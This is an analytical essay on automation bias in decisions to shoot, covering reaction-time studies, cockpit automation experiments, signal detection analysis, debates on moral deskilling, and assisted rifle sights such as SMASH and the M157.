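# Automation bias and assisted aiming: how machine aids affect the decision to shoot

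## How a decision to shoot is made, and what a machine can take over

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits, where people sometimes obeyed a computer's message even though the gauges next to it showed that the message was false. It can also affect decisions to shoot. Soldiers and police officers increasingly use sights that compute where to aim, displays that draw a box around a possible target, and software that classifies a person as armed or unarmed or advises whether to fire. A person still pulls the trigger, but there is disagreement about how having a machine do part of the work affects that person's judgement, especially when time is short.

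Few experiments have directly tested shooters using such aids. Much of the evidence comes from flight simulators, computer-screen tasks and reaction-time tests. Applying those findings to shooting requires knowing which part of a shooting each task resembles.

### From noticing to firing

A shooting has five steps. The shooter notices a person or object, identifies it, decides whether to fire, aims, and fires. Police trainers use a similar scheme, which *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) describes as observe, orient, decide and act. Splitting "act" into aiming and firing is useful because a machine can help with one and not the other.

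The steps in a decision to shoot don't always happen in the same order. In about three quarters of the 271 Philadelphia police shootings that Blair and colleagues review, the officer had a gun out before deciding to shoot. Officers can also aim before deciding, and they often aim before they know what the other person is holding.

The limits of eyesight make noticing difficult. Heusler and Sutter (2022) point out in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* that sharp vision covers only about two degrees of the visual field, and that the eye takes in no new information while it jumps from one point to the next. At six metres, two degrees is a patch roughly 20 centimetres across, so an officer looking at a man's face does not see his hand sharply.

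James, James and Vila (2016) describe an analysis of police shootings by Fachner and Carter, who used the term "threat perception failure" for identification errors in which the officer wrongly believes that a person is armed, for instance because a mobile phone looks like a gun. The officer may then apply the rules on lethal force correctly, aim well and hit an unarmed person. Heusler and Sutter also mention an experiment with videos of actors who drew either a revolver or a wallet. Viewers showed little bias early in the movement but became more inclined to expect a weapon as they saw more of it.

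Deciding whether to shoot is a separate step, because not everyone with a gun should be shot. The shooter may then have to reverse a decision to shoot because the object turns out to be a passport or the suspect drops the weapon. This requires response inhibition, the ability to stop a prepared or habitual action. Heusler and Sutter cite research in realistic military scenarios in which this kind of control played a considerable part in whether people shot correctly.

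Researchers usually test all these steps at once with a shoot/don't-shoot task, in which people must fire at threats and hold fire on everyone else. Heusler and Sutter's version used police cadets, live ammunition and a life-size video of a wanted man. In one pair of scenes, he talks on the phone for about 13 seconds, then draws an object with his free hand and points it at the camera. The object is a silver pistol in one scene and a red passport in the other. The number of wrong shots does not show which step failed. A cadet who shoots the man with the passport may have mistaken it for a gun, or may have recognised it a fraction of a second too late to stop pulling the trigger.

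### How much time there is

Blair and colleagues measured the last part of this sequence. They had 24 officers, most with experience in SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams, confront students who played armed suspects ten feet away. The officer's pistol was already aimed. Each suspect held a pistol pointing at the ground or at their own head. After the officer ordered them to drop it, they either surrendered or tried to shoot. The pistols fired wax marking cartridges, and the researchers counted video frames from the first movement of the suspect's gun hand.

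Suspects who started with the gun pointing at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. Officers, with their guns already on target, fired an average of 380 milliseconds after the suspect's hand first moved, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 159 exchanges the researchers could time, including those where suspects started with the gun at their own heads, the officer fired first in 62, the suspect fired first in 78, and both fired together in 19.

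An officer whose gun is already aimed can fail to shoot before a suspect whose gun points at the floor, because the suspect has already decided and only has to move, while the officer must first see the movement, interpret it and choose a response. Blair and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of civilians raced to press a row of buttons. Those who reacted made the movement itself about 21 milliseconds faster than those who started the race, but they took more than 200 milliseconds to begin.

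Officers in this experiment had already aimed and had done most of the identification, since they knew that the suspect had a gun. Other tests suggest how long those steps take. Blair and colleagues report that officers in Tempe, Arizona, took 310 milliseconds to fire at a single light, with 230 spent on mental processing and 80 on moving the finger. When the officers had to read several rows of lights before deciding, the time rose to 560 milliseconds, and 9% of them fired when they should have held. Raising the gun adds more time. Lexipol's *Action vs. Reaction* gives an average of 1.3 seconds to bring a pistol up from behind the leg, find the sights and fire one round, though it is a weaker source because it is an article from a police-training company.

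These figures come from favourable conditions. The rooms were well lit, the only suspect stood still, and nobody could die. The officers hit the suspect in 88% of the exchanges. Blair and colleagues say that police in real shootings hit less than half the time, and they expect real reactions to be slower.

The 380 milliseconds begin when the suspect moves, so officers can do some of the judging before then. There may be ten seconds of talk first, or a minute, and Blair and colleagues advise officers to use distance and cover so that they depend less on their reactions. The timing of a machine aid's warning matters a great deal, because a user can check one that arrives while the man is still on the phone but not one that arrives as he draws.

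### What each device assists

The devices differ in the step they help with, and so in the kind of mistake they can introduce.

| Step | Device | What it supplies | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Target cue | A box or arrow that draws the eye to a possible target | Finding out what the marked thing is |
| Identify | Identification aid | A label such as friend, foe, armed or unarmed | Judging whether the label is right |
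| Decide | Shoot/hold advice | A recommendation to fire or hold fire | Accepting or rejecting it |
| Aim | Ordinary optical sight | A magnified view or an aiming dot | Target choice, allowance for distance and movement, timing |
| Aim and fire | Fire-control sight | A computed aiming point and, in some designs, the moment of the shot | Choosing the target and committing to the shot |

Both kinds of sight are aiming aids, which help the shooter place or time a shot on a target the shooter has chosen. An ordinary optical sight produces almost no output that the shooter could rely on too much. It does not identify who is in view, and a magnifying one may even help the shooter see that an apparent rifle is a broom. A fire-control sight does produce an output, a solution for hitting a particular target, but that solution can be excellent even when the target is a civilian. If such a sight affects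 judgement about people, it must do so indirectly, for instance by leaving less time for a second look.

Target cues, identification aids and shoot/hold advice all give information about the world, which can be false. Users also confuse one kind of aid with another. Suppose software draws a box around anything with a human outline, and a soldier under fire sees a box appear around a figure on a roof. If she takes the box to mean "enemy", she is relying on the software for an identification it never made, and neither she nor the software has checked whether the figure is armed.

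### Relying too much, and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates with cars and missile defence. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, an officer fires because the display labels a phone as a gun, even though the phone is in plain view. An omission error is failing to act or notice because the machine gave no alert. For example, a soldier watches the two men the display has drawn boxes around and never looks at a third man, standing in a doorway, whom it has not marked.

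The words "although contrary evidence was available" limit what counts as bias. If the officer could not see the hand at all, and the aid is right 19 times out of 20, then trusting it was reasonable, and the shooting was a tragedy but not an instance of bias. This distinction is hard to draw in a shooting, because evidence that a calm observer can see on the video may be out of reach for someone with 380 milliseconds.

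Complacency, a related idea, is reduced monitoring of an aid, usually one that has worked well for a long time. A complacent user can go for months without an error because the aid seldom fails, and the lapse in monitoring shows only when it does. Complacency most naturally leads to omission errors.

People also sometimes reject a machine's advice when following it would give better results, which is called algorithm aversion. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, use two older terms for similar errors: "misuse" for acting on an aid uncritically and "disuse" for ignoring it or giving it too little weight. Calibrated trust, the desirable state between the two, means relying on an aid in keeping with its actual reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct. A single incident rarely shows whether someone's trust was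 calibrated, because even ideal reliance on an imperfect aid leads to some disasters.

It is still unclear why people over-rely on machines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two explanations. On the "cognitive heuristic" account, people follow the machine as a mental shortcut, because that is less work than checking. On the "overtrust" account, they follow it because they think it is better than it is. The difference matters in practice because telling users the true error rate should help if the cause is overtrust, but users who are taking a shortcut may already know the error rate and follow the machine anyway.

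### The simulated-flight experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) directly compared cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called theirs the first study to do so. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol lined up with a moving circle, using a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and displayed what to do. Its message was correct for 88 events. For six it displayed nothing, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.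 The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

Students who had no aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events without a message (3%), while those with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

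Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. Based on Skitka's averages, the aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how bad each kind of mistake is. In a student experiment, one missed gauge is as bad as any other, but in a shooting one wrong "armed" could outweigh a great many right ones.

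The aid caught 94% of events, but the students guessed that it caught 81%. They underestimated it and still made errors by following it, which doesn't fit the overtrust account, at least in its simplest form. However, students who felt that the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges, made more errors of both kinds. In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka stressed that people save mental effort because they see no reason to scan the gauges if the computer will get it right. The article also lists people's tendency to try less hard when they share a task with others, and their habit of treating the computer as an authority.

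The experiment has a proper comparison group for omission errors but not for commission errors, because a student without an aid cannot follow a false instruction from it. The 65% therefore measures how often students obeyed a wrong message, not how much worse they did than unaided students would have. The experiment also does not show whether the students failed to look at the gauges or looked and overruled them.

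They were also students. But trained pilots did no better in a simulation, described in Aviation Today, in which the engine display falsely reported a fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Virtually all of them still shut the engine down, and later said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. The article also mentions a study by other researchers that does include a comparison. In that study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The article gives little beyond those two percentages, so they are only suggestive.

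Skitka's task only partly resembles a decision to shoot. A gauge the aid fails to announce is like the man in the doorway with no box around him, and a false instruction is like bad advice to fire. But a gauge in the task stayed in the red for up to ten seconds, so the students had ample time to check the aid and still relied on it too heavily. The experiment cannot show what they would have done with half a second to decide and a life at stake.

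### Sensitivity and readiness to fire

People with an aid may shoot more unarmed men than people without one even if the aid has not made them worse at telling who is armed. It might instead have made them more willing to shoot. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for analysing yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, separates the ability to tell who is armed from the willingness to shoot, which a count of wrong shots mixes together.

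Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a person tells threats from non-threats, whatever their readiness to fire. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person requires before firing. The theory assumes that every encounter produces some amount of evidence of a threat in the shooter's mind. Armed people produce more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap, since some phones look very like guns. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′. The criterion is the point beyond which the shooter fires, counted from the midpoint between the curves, so that a negative c means a greater readiness to shoot. With H for the share of armed people at whom the shooter fires, F for the same share among the unarmed, and z for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve:

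d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

In a hypothetical set of 100 encounters, 20 are with armed people and the shooter has a d′ of 2. At c = 0, the criterion lies midway between the curves, and the shooter fires at 84% of the armed people and 16% of the unarmed, or about 17 of the 20 and 13 of the 80. An aid that lowers c to −0.5, perhaps by drawing a red box around everyone, would raise those shares to 93% and 31%. An aid that sharpens the view might instead raise d′ to 3 and leave c at 0.

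| | d′ | c | Armed people fired at (of 20) | Unarmed people fired at (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 2 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| Aid that raises readiness to fire | 2 | −0.5 | 19 | 25 |
| Aid that improves discrimination | 3 | 0 | 19 | 5 |

The red boxes have made the shooter readier to fire, but the shooter's ability to tell armed people from unarmed ones has not changed. The shooter fires at two more armed people and twelve more unarmed ones. The two aids look equally good in the armed column alone. An experiment on any of these devices therefore has to report results for both groups, because hits on real threats alone reveal almost nothing about judgement.

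Good advice from an aid works by moving the shooter's criterion. Suppose an identification aid flags 18 of the 20 armed people and, wrongly, 8 of the 80 unarmed, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the shooter's own. Then 18 of the 26 flagged people are armed, as are 2 of the 74 unflagged. If a wrong shot and a missed threat count as equally bad, the shooter should need only fairly weak evidence to fire at a flagged person (c of about −0.4) but very strong evidence to fire at an unflagged one (c of about 1.8). A shooter who did this would fire at about 17 of the armed people and 2 of the unarmed. The shooter's own d′ is still 2, but shooter and aid together perform as if it were about 2.9.

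Bartlett and McCarley call this the contingent criterion model, and people fall short of it. In their experiments, volunteers judged whether a picture of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The volunteers' sensitivity with the aid stayed well below the ideal. Of seven models of how a person and a machine might combine their judgements, the two least efficient came closest to what people did. Displaying the strength of the aid's evidence made little difference. In earlier studies that Bartlett and McCarley review, people shifted their criterion toward the aid's advice, but by less than its accuracy justified. This is the reverse of automation bias, and it could be just as deadly if an officer discounts an aid's advice that a man is holding a phone.

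## Three views of what aids do to a shooter's judgement

Shooters can follow a machine's wrong advice or ignore its right advice, and writers on military technology disagree about which to expect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues divide most of these writers into pessimists, who think aids will make soldiers' decisions worse, and optimists, who expect better decisions and fewer civilian deaths. Dobos and colleagues are sceptical of both views, because soldiers may give an aid too little weight for it to do either harm or good.

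Hardly any of these writers discuss rifle sights. Most have drones, missiles, targeting software or autonomous robots in mind, and their arguments apply to some of a shooter's devices much better than to others.

### Why aids might make judgement worse

Judging whether a half-hidden object is a gun takes effort, which a shooter can avoid by trusting a label on a display. Dobos and colleagues connect this with the "cognitive miser", a term that the psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor introduced in 1984 for people who take shortcuts because they can process only so much information. Shooters are more tempted to trust the label without checking when the aid is usually right, because most checks then find no error.

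Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, puts more weight on overtrust, the false belief that decision-support software surpasses human abilities. She adds that the software produces targets faster than people can verify them, and that operators in Gaza spent only seconds approving a strike. Her examples come from bombing campaigns with thousands of targets. A patrol that meets one man at a gate has no backlog of targets to verify, but a display that kept drawing boxes around windows and doorways could similarly overload a soldier.

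People also have less reason to check a decision if they don't feel responsible for it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do with it. One reason is that they are remote from the people affected. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% when they could not. Another reason is that users may treat the computer as a member of their group and shift some of the responsibility to it.

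Users may also come to treat the machine as an authority. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a program that hospitals use to judge when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation, but staff who have found it reliable for years may follow it by default. A doctor can then tell herself that the computer made the decision to end life support. An officer who shot a man whom the display had marked as armed could likewise tell himself that the computer made the decision.

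Cummings presents the moral buffer only as a possibility, and her main example is missiles with a range of over 1,000 miles. Remoteness matters less for someone with a rifle, and a magnifying sight may even make the other person's face look closer. But she also draws on the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who thinks killing through a device creates emotional distance. His examples include thermal sights, which soldiers mount on rifles and which show a person only as a glowing shape. She also cites another flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, from 2000, which best supports her link between responsibility and checking. In it, people who had to justify their performance made fewer omission and commission errors.

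In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Vallor (2013) warns of a slower harm, the "moral deskilling" of soldiers. She follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire good moral judgement by practice, just as they become honest by repeatedly telling the truth. If machines make the judgements, soldiers stop practising, and the skill fades or never forms. She thinks giving a human a veto does not solve this, because a person is fit to overrule a decision only after making many of the same kind and learning from the mistakes. If the machine makes all the decisions, nobody gets that experience.

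Vallor argues that moral expertise is what allows a person to see the right course quickly, without calculation. This is a reply to the objection that soldiers under fire make snap judgements anyway, with little moral reflection for a machine to displace.

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, calls moral deskilling a tangible threat, but he, like Vallor, is mainly concerned with weapons that take over far more than a rifle sight does. A soldier with a fire-control sight gets less practice at marksmanship but still has to choose whom to shoot. Vallor's concern applies more closely to a display that labels everyone as armed or unarmed, because the soldier then gets less practice at reading hands and clothing. Some scholars question her diagnosis. Hovd, in *Tools of war and virtue*, points to the structure of military institutions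 as a source of deskilling, and *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, in the Journal of Military Ethics, questions whether deskilling is the right concept for analysing autonomous weapons.

Vallor says that whether a technology deskills its users is an empirical question. She thinks AI could also improve soldiers' moral skills, by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield or giving feedback on past decisions. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she calls this potential ambiguous, though she says market and cultural forces do not currently favour the better outcome. She argues from philosophy and from comparisons with trades such as machining and nursing, not from measurements of soldiers. To test her argument, researchers would have to take an aid away after months of use and see how well its users judged without it.

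### Why aids might make judgement better

Optimists argue that an aided soldier should be compared with real soldiers, not with a calm and faultless one. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Over a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. Arkin expects machines to behave better than this, though not perfectly.

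Arkin argues for autonomous robots, and part of his case does not apply to aids. A robot can hold fire when in doubt because it need not protect itself, and it has no fear or anger. A soldier using an aiming aid still feels fear and can still die by waiting. But aids could have some of the other advantages he lists, such as better sensors and the ability to combine information from many sources quickly. They might also counter "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. Arkin (2015) also welcomes the idea of advisory systems that would help human soldiers make ethical decisions.

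Arkin cites the belief that scenario fulfilment, the tendency to fit new information to what one already expects, contributed to the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Cummings blames the same disaster on a display that did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew thought it was descending toward them when it was climbing. The two explanations are compatible, because an aid can correct a fixed idea only if its display makes the contradiction easy to see.

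*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) makes a more practical case, based on several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Troops may fixate on a target and miss people who wander into the area. Software could alert them to such people, spot a red cross or red crescent they had overlooked, or warn that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they had been following. Each alert gives a reason to hold fire. A false one may let an enemy escape or get a soldier killed, but it doesn't direct anyone to shoot a civilian. A pessimist would answer that troops who get used to the alerts may assume that nobody is there when they don't get one.

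Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake that such an aid might have prevented. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement through high-power scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants a human to make the final decision. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that advocates for fewer civilian casualties, takes a similar position in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

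Optimists about aiming aids mostly argue that better aim means fewer stray shots. SMARTSHOOTER makes SMASH, a rifle-mounted fire-control sight that tracks a target the shooter selects. According to Autonomy Global's *SmartShooter Further Expands AI-Powered Fire-Control Systems for Frontline Counter-Drone Operations*, the sight releases the round only when the trajectory ensures a hit. SMARTSHOOTER says its sights minimise friendly casualties and collateral damage. Doron Levi, one of the company's regional directors, goes further in Kogosowski (2024), *UVID Dronetech 2024*, claiming that the sight reduces combat stress, and the mistakes it causes, by doing the ballistic calculations.

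The seller makes these claims without giving data on how well users choose their targets. The field trials that Autonomy Global mentions involved shooting down drones, so they didn't test judgement about people. Levi's claim is still somewhat plausible, because someone who doesn't have to estimate distance or aim ahead of a moving target may have more attention to spare for what the target is holding.

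Even perfect aim would prevent only some civilian casualties. In a 2018 press comment on CNA's *Larry Lewis* page, Lewis names two main causes. One is collateral damage, in which forces attack a valid target and hit civilians nearby. The other is misidentification, in which they attack civilians by mistake. Lewis and Ilachinski concede that a precision-guided weapon does not help against misidentification.

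With a rifle, better aim can even increase the harm. Suppose that shooters fire 100 single shots, that they aim 10 of them at the wrong person, and that one miss in 20 hits a bystander. If half of all shots hit their target, the shooters hit 5 wrongly chosen people and, on average, 2.5 bystanders. If an aid raises the hit rate to 90%, they hit 9 wrongly chosen people and 0.5 bystanders. With h for the hit rate, m for the share of shots aimed at the wrong person, and b for the chance that a miss hits a bystander, the expected number of innocent people hit per shot is

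m × h + b × (1 − h)

Better aim lowers this number only if b is greater than m. If shooters instead keep firing until they hit, they hit all 10 wrongly chosen people with or without the aid, but better aim cuts the number of bystanders hit from about 5 to less than 1. Both calculations assume that the aid does not change m, and pessimists and optimists disagree about whether it does.

### Why aids might change little

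Both camps assume that users pay attention to an aid. Dobos and colleagues came to doubt this after an experiment in which AI-style labels made no detectable difference to Australian cadets' decisions to shoot. One explanation they give is that people prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information, especially when the stakes are high. People have relied on their eyes all their lives, and may keep doing so even if they think the machine is probably accurate. Another explanation is that people who know an aid makes mistakes may distrust it and ignore it altogether.

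These explanations lead to different predictions. If people prefer to rely on their own eyes, an aid should matter little in good light at close range, but much more at dusk or through smoke, when they can't see well. If they distrust machines, poor visibility should make less difference, but months of accurate labels might lead them to trust the aid.

The sceptical view applies mainly to aids that give information. A soldier can ignore a label, but a sight that delays the shot until the aim is right changes when the rifle fires, whatever the soldier thinks of it. A target cue such as a bright box may also have some effect on a soldier who distrusts it, because it is hard not to look at.

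If the sceptics are right, that is only partly reassuring, because an officer who ignores a correct "unarmed" label and shoots loses the benefit the optimists promised. Dobos and colleagues also limit their claim to certain circumstances, and suggest that an aid's effect may depend on training, trust and how reliable people think it is.

### What the disagreement turns on

Each of the three views could be right about different devices, so it is more useful to ask narrower questions that can be answered with experiments and real cases.

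If a sight saves half a second of aiming, a shooter can use it to look at the person's hands again or to fire sooner. The optimistic view depends on at least some shooters looking again. Pessimists expect shooters to fire sooner, especially if they know how quickly an armed opponent can fire. Experimenters have to record both when people shoot and how many unarmed people they shoot, because a faster shot is not necessarily a worse one.

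Pessimists expect users to follow an aid's false labels even when they can see evidence against them, and to overlook threats that the aid has not marked. Optimists can accept some of these errors if the aid prevents more harm than it causes. Sceptics expect users to catch many false labels but also to disregard many correct ones.

The effects of deadlines, fatigue and fear are also unclear. A person with no time to check the machine's answer may accept it, or may not have time to read it. Kahn and colleagues say that time limits and stress can increase or reduce automation bias. The same pressures impair people who have no aid, so a fair test has to put people with and without the aid under them.

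Whether training helps may depend on what is going wrong. People who follow the machine to save effort may need practice at catching its failures, while people who have lost the skill of judging need practice without it. Sceptics think people instead need to learn when to give an aid more weight. A course that teaches soldiers to doubt the machine could leave them less willing to believe it when it correctly labels a man as unarmed.

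## Does faster, easier aiming shorten the judgement before a shot?

An assisted sight leaves the choice of target to the shooter, but it may affect that choice by changing how long the shooter looks before firing. No published experiment seems to have counted how often shooters fire at people they should have spared, with and without an aiming aid. The evidence comes from official weapons tests, which mostly count hits, and from experiments on similar tasks.

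### What assisted sights do

SMASH, a fire-control sight made by SMARTSHOOTER, works as a red-dot sight, which shows the shooter a single aiming dot, until the user switches on the fire control (BGR, *US Marines Are Using This New Anti-Drone Smart Scope*). According to Wasserbly (2023), image processing then picks out a target in view, and the display puts a box around it. The shooter selects the target and locks on to it with a switch near the front of the rifle. The computer tracks the target and, if it is moving, works out how far ahead of it to aim. When the shooter pulls the trigger, the rifle fires only if the sight is lined up for a hit, so it does not fire if the target moves or the aim is off (Donlon, 2020, *US Army testing "guaranteed hit" smart scope*).

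Scott Thompson, who runs the company's US operations, says shooters can turn this restriction off and fire at will (Schogol, 2026, *Marines on way to Middle East seen using rifles*).

The automatic box makes SMASH a target cue as well as an aiming aid. Thompson told Schogol (2026), in *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*, that users can identify a target on their own or with guidance from the detection system. A shooter who follows the boxes has had help noticing a target before starting to aim.

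The US military is buying SMASH mainly to shoot down small drones. Schogol reports that a Pentagon task force ordered just over 200 of the sights for $6.1 million in March 2026, and that the Army then placed an order worth $10.7 million. On 1 October, *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reported a contract worth up to $150 million. Someone aiming at a drone does not have to judge whether it is a civilian, although it could belong to their own side. But SMASH also works on ground targets, and a soldier who carries it for use against drones will also have it on the rifle when encountering people.

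The US Army's XM157, now the M157, gives less help. It is a magnifying sight with a laser rangefinder, environmental sensors and a computer that calculates the bullet's path, according to *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)* from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that independently assesses new weapons. Soldiers using it don't have to estimate distance or bullet drop. DOT&E lists no function that tracks a target or controls the trigger, so the soldier still has to put the aiming mark on the target and decide when to fire.

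The Army began issuing the M157 sight in March 2024, and its test record is mixed. After a demonstration in October 2023, soldiers rated its usability "below average/failing", and DOT&E gave the rifle and sight together a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. When the Army tested the weapons again a year later, after making changes, soldiers qualified consistently and could hit targets at long distances. But they still complained about the sight's ergonomics, and most of the M250 automatic rifles fitted with it lost their zero, the alignment between where the sight points and where the bullets go. A soldier who relies on the computed mark may not notice the lost zero until the shots start to miss.

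In July 2025 DOT&E ended its oversight of operational testing for the rifles and the sight, on the grounds that this testing was complete. POGO, a watchdog group, instead presents the decision in the context of cuts that removed more than half of DOT&E's staff and a fall from 251 to 152 in the number of programmes with planned operational testing. DOT&E's published findings cover hits, lethality, reliability and comfort, but not how often soldiers fired at the wrong person.

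Rapid Target Acquisition, also a US Army system, lets a soldier aim without raising the rifle to the eye. A thermal sight on the rifle wirelessly sends its picture and aiming mark to the soldier's night-vision goggles. *Army's New Sighting System Could Lead to Reckless Shooting and Fratricide* (Cox, 2020) describes how soldiers can use it to fire from the hip or to hold the rifle over a wall while staying behind it.

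The three systems save time on different things. Rapid Target Acquisition saves the time it takes to raise the rifle and find the sights, which matters most at close range. The M157 saves time on calculation at long range, where the shooter often has more time. SMASH can save the shooter the effort of following a moving target, but it can also delay the shot, because the rifle doesn't fire until the aim is right.

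### A likely hit on the wrong person

SMASH calculates only whether a bullet will hit the object in the box. Whether a soldier may lawfully shoot a man depends on other facts, such as whether he is fighting, surrendering or too badly wounded to do anything. For a police officer, it depends on the danger the man poses at that moment.

According to Donlon, SMASH's developers claim that it prevents stray bullets from hitting nearby civilians. Even if it does, it does not protect someone the shooter has targeted by mistake.

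A sight that times the shot also creates a problem that ordinary rifles mostly don't have. An ordinary rifle fires almost as soon as the shooter pulls the trigger, but with this kind of sight, the shooter pulls the trigger first and the rifle fires when the alignment is good. If the man being aimed at drops his gun in between, the sight still marks him as the target. The shooter has to notice the change and call off the shot, presumably by letting go of the trigger. But the delay could also give a hasty shooter a chance to reconsider that an ordinary rifle would not have given.

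The length of the delay depends on how precise the alignment has to be. Tweedell, in *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a set of US Army Research Laboratory slides, describes a planned test in which an augmented trigger would release the shot only when the aim falls within a certain area on the target. A smaller area should give better hits but longer waits. Tweedell proposes measuring this trade-off in terms of hits and lethality. Researchers could use the same equipment to measure how often people manage to call off a shot during the wait.

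### Where the saved time goes

Suppose that a soldier searching a house sees a man turn towards her with something dark in his hand. She takes 0.9 seconds to look and decide that it is a pistol, then 0.6 seconds to aim. The object is a phone, and its lit screen comes into view 1.2 seconds after he starts to turn. Now suppose that a sight cuts her aiming time to 0.2 seconds. These figures are invented.

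| | Looking and deciding | Aiming | Shot fired at | What she is doing when the screen appears (1.2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.9 s | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | Aiming, having decided to fire |
| Aid, with the saved time used to look | 1.3 s | 0.2 s | 1.5 s | Still looking and undecided |
| Aid, with the shot brought forward | 0.9 s | 0.2 s | 1.1 s | She has already fired |

If she uses the 0.4 seconds the aid saves to look, she sees the phone before she has decided anything, but if she fires 0.4 seconds sooner, the screen appears too late. Without the aid, the screen appears 0.3 seconds before the shot, so she could still hold her fire, but she would have to notice it while lining up her sights and then stop an action she has prepared. Slow aiming gives her unintended time to reconsider, and a faster sight removes that time unless she deliberately delays the shot.

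If the man does have a pistol and would fire it after 1.3 seconds, she fires first only if she shoots sooner instead of looking for longer. Looking for longer protects a man holding a phone but puts the soldier at greater risk when the man has a gun, and no sight can remove that trade-off.

The example treats looking and aiming as separate stages, but often they aren't. In the experiment by Blair and colleagues, the officers had their pistols aimed before the suspect moved, so a faster sight would have saved them no time when deciding whether to fire. Shooters can also judge while they aim, and the type of sight affects how well they see. With iron sights, the shooter lines up the target with a notch near the eye and a post near the muzzle, but can focus sharply on only one of the three at a time. A red dot appears far away, near the target, so the shooter can keep the target in focus. A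 red dot could therefore improve the view of the man's hands even if the shot comes no sooner. A comparison of the two sights that records only speed and hits cannot show whether shooters use that better view.

Several pressures favour firing earlier. In a study by Blair and colleagues, suspects needed less than 0.4 seconds, on average, to raise a gun from the ground and fire, so the time saved by faster aiming can be longer than the whole exchange. An officer who has learned this in training has a strong reason to fire as soon as the sight allows. Shooting drills may also encourage earlier shots if they reward speed and use only targets that the shooter is supposed to hit. A sight that shows a good aiming solution might also feel like a signal to fire, though this is a guess that would need testing.

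Shooters have more reason to look again if they are behind cover, far away or not yet under fire, if they have orders to confirm what a person is holding, or if they expect to have to justify the shot afterwards. Confidence in the sight could also encourage them to wait, because someone who expects the first bullet to hit has less reason to start shooting early than someone who expects to miss a few times. The same sight could therefore shorten judgement when soldiers clear a room but lengthen it when they guard a gate.

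### Why frequent firing makes it hard to stop

The danger in the last row of the table is greater if people also find it hard to stop a shot they have begun. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, studied this with simulated guns and live actors. They based their experiment on a computer test in which people respond to every digit except 3. Because 3 appears only about one time in nine, responding becomes a habit, and people often respond to the 3 too.

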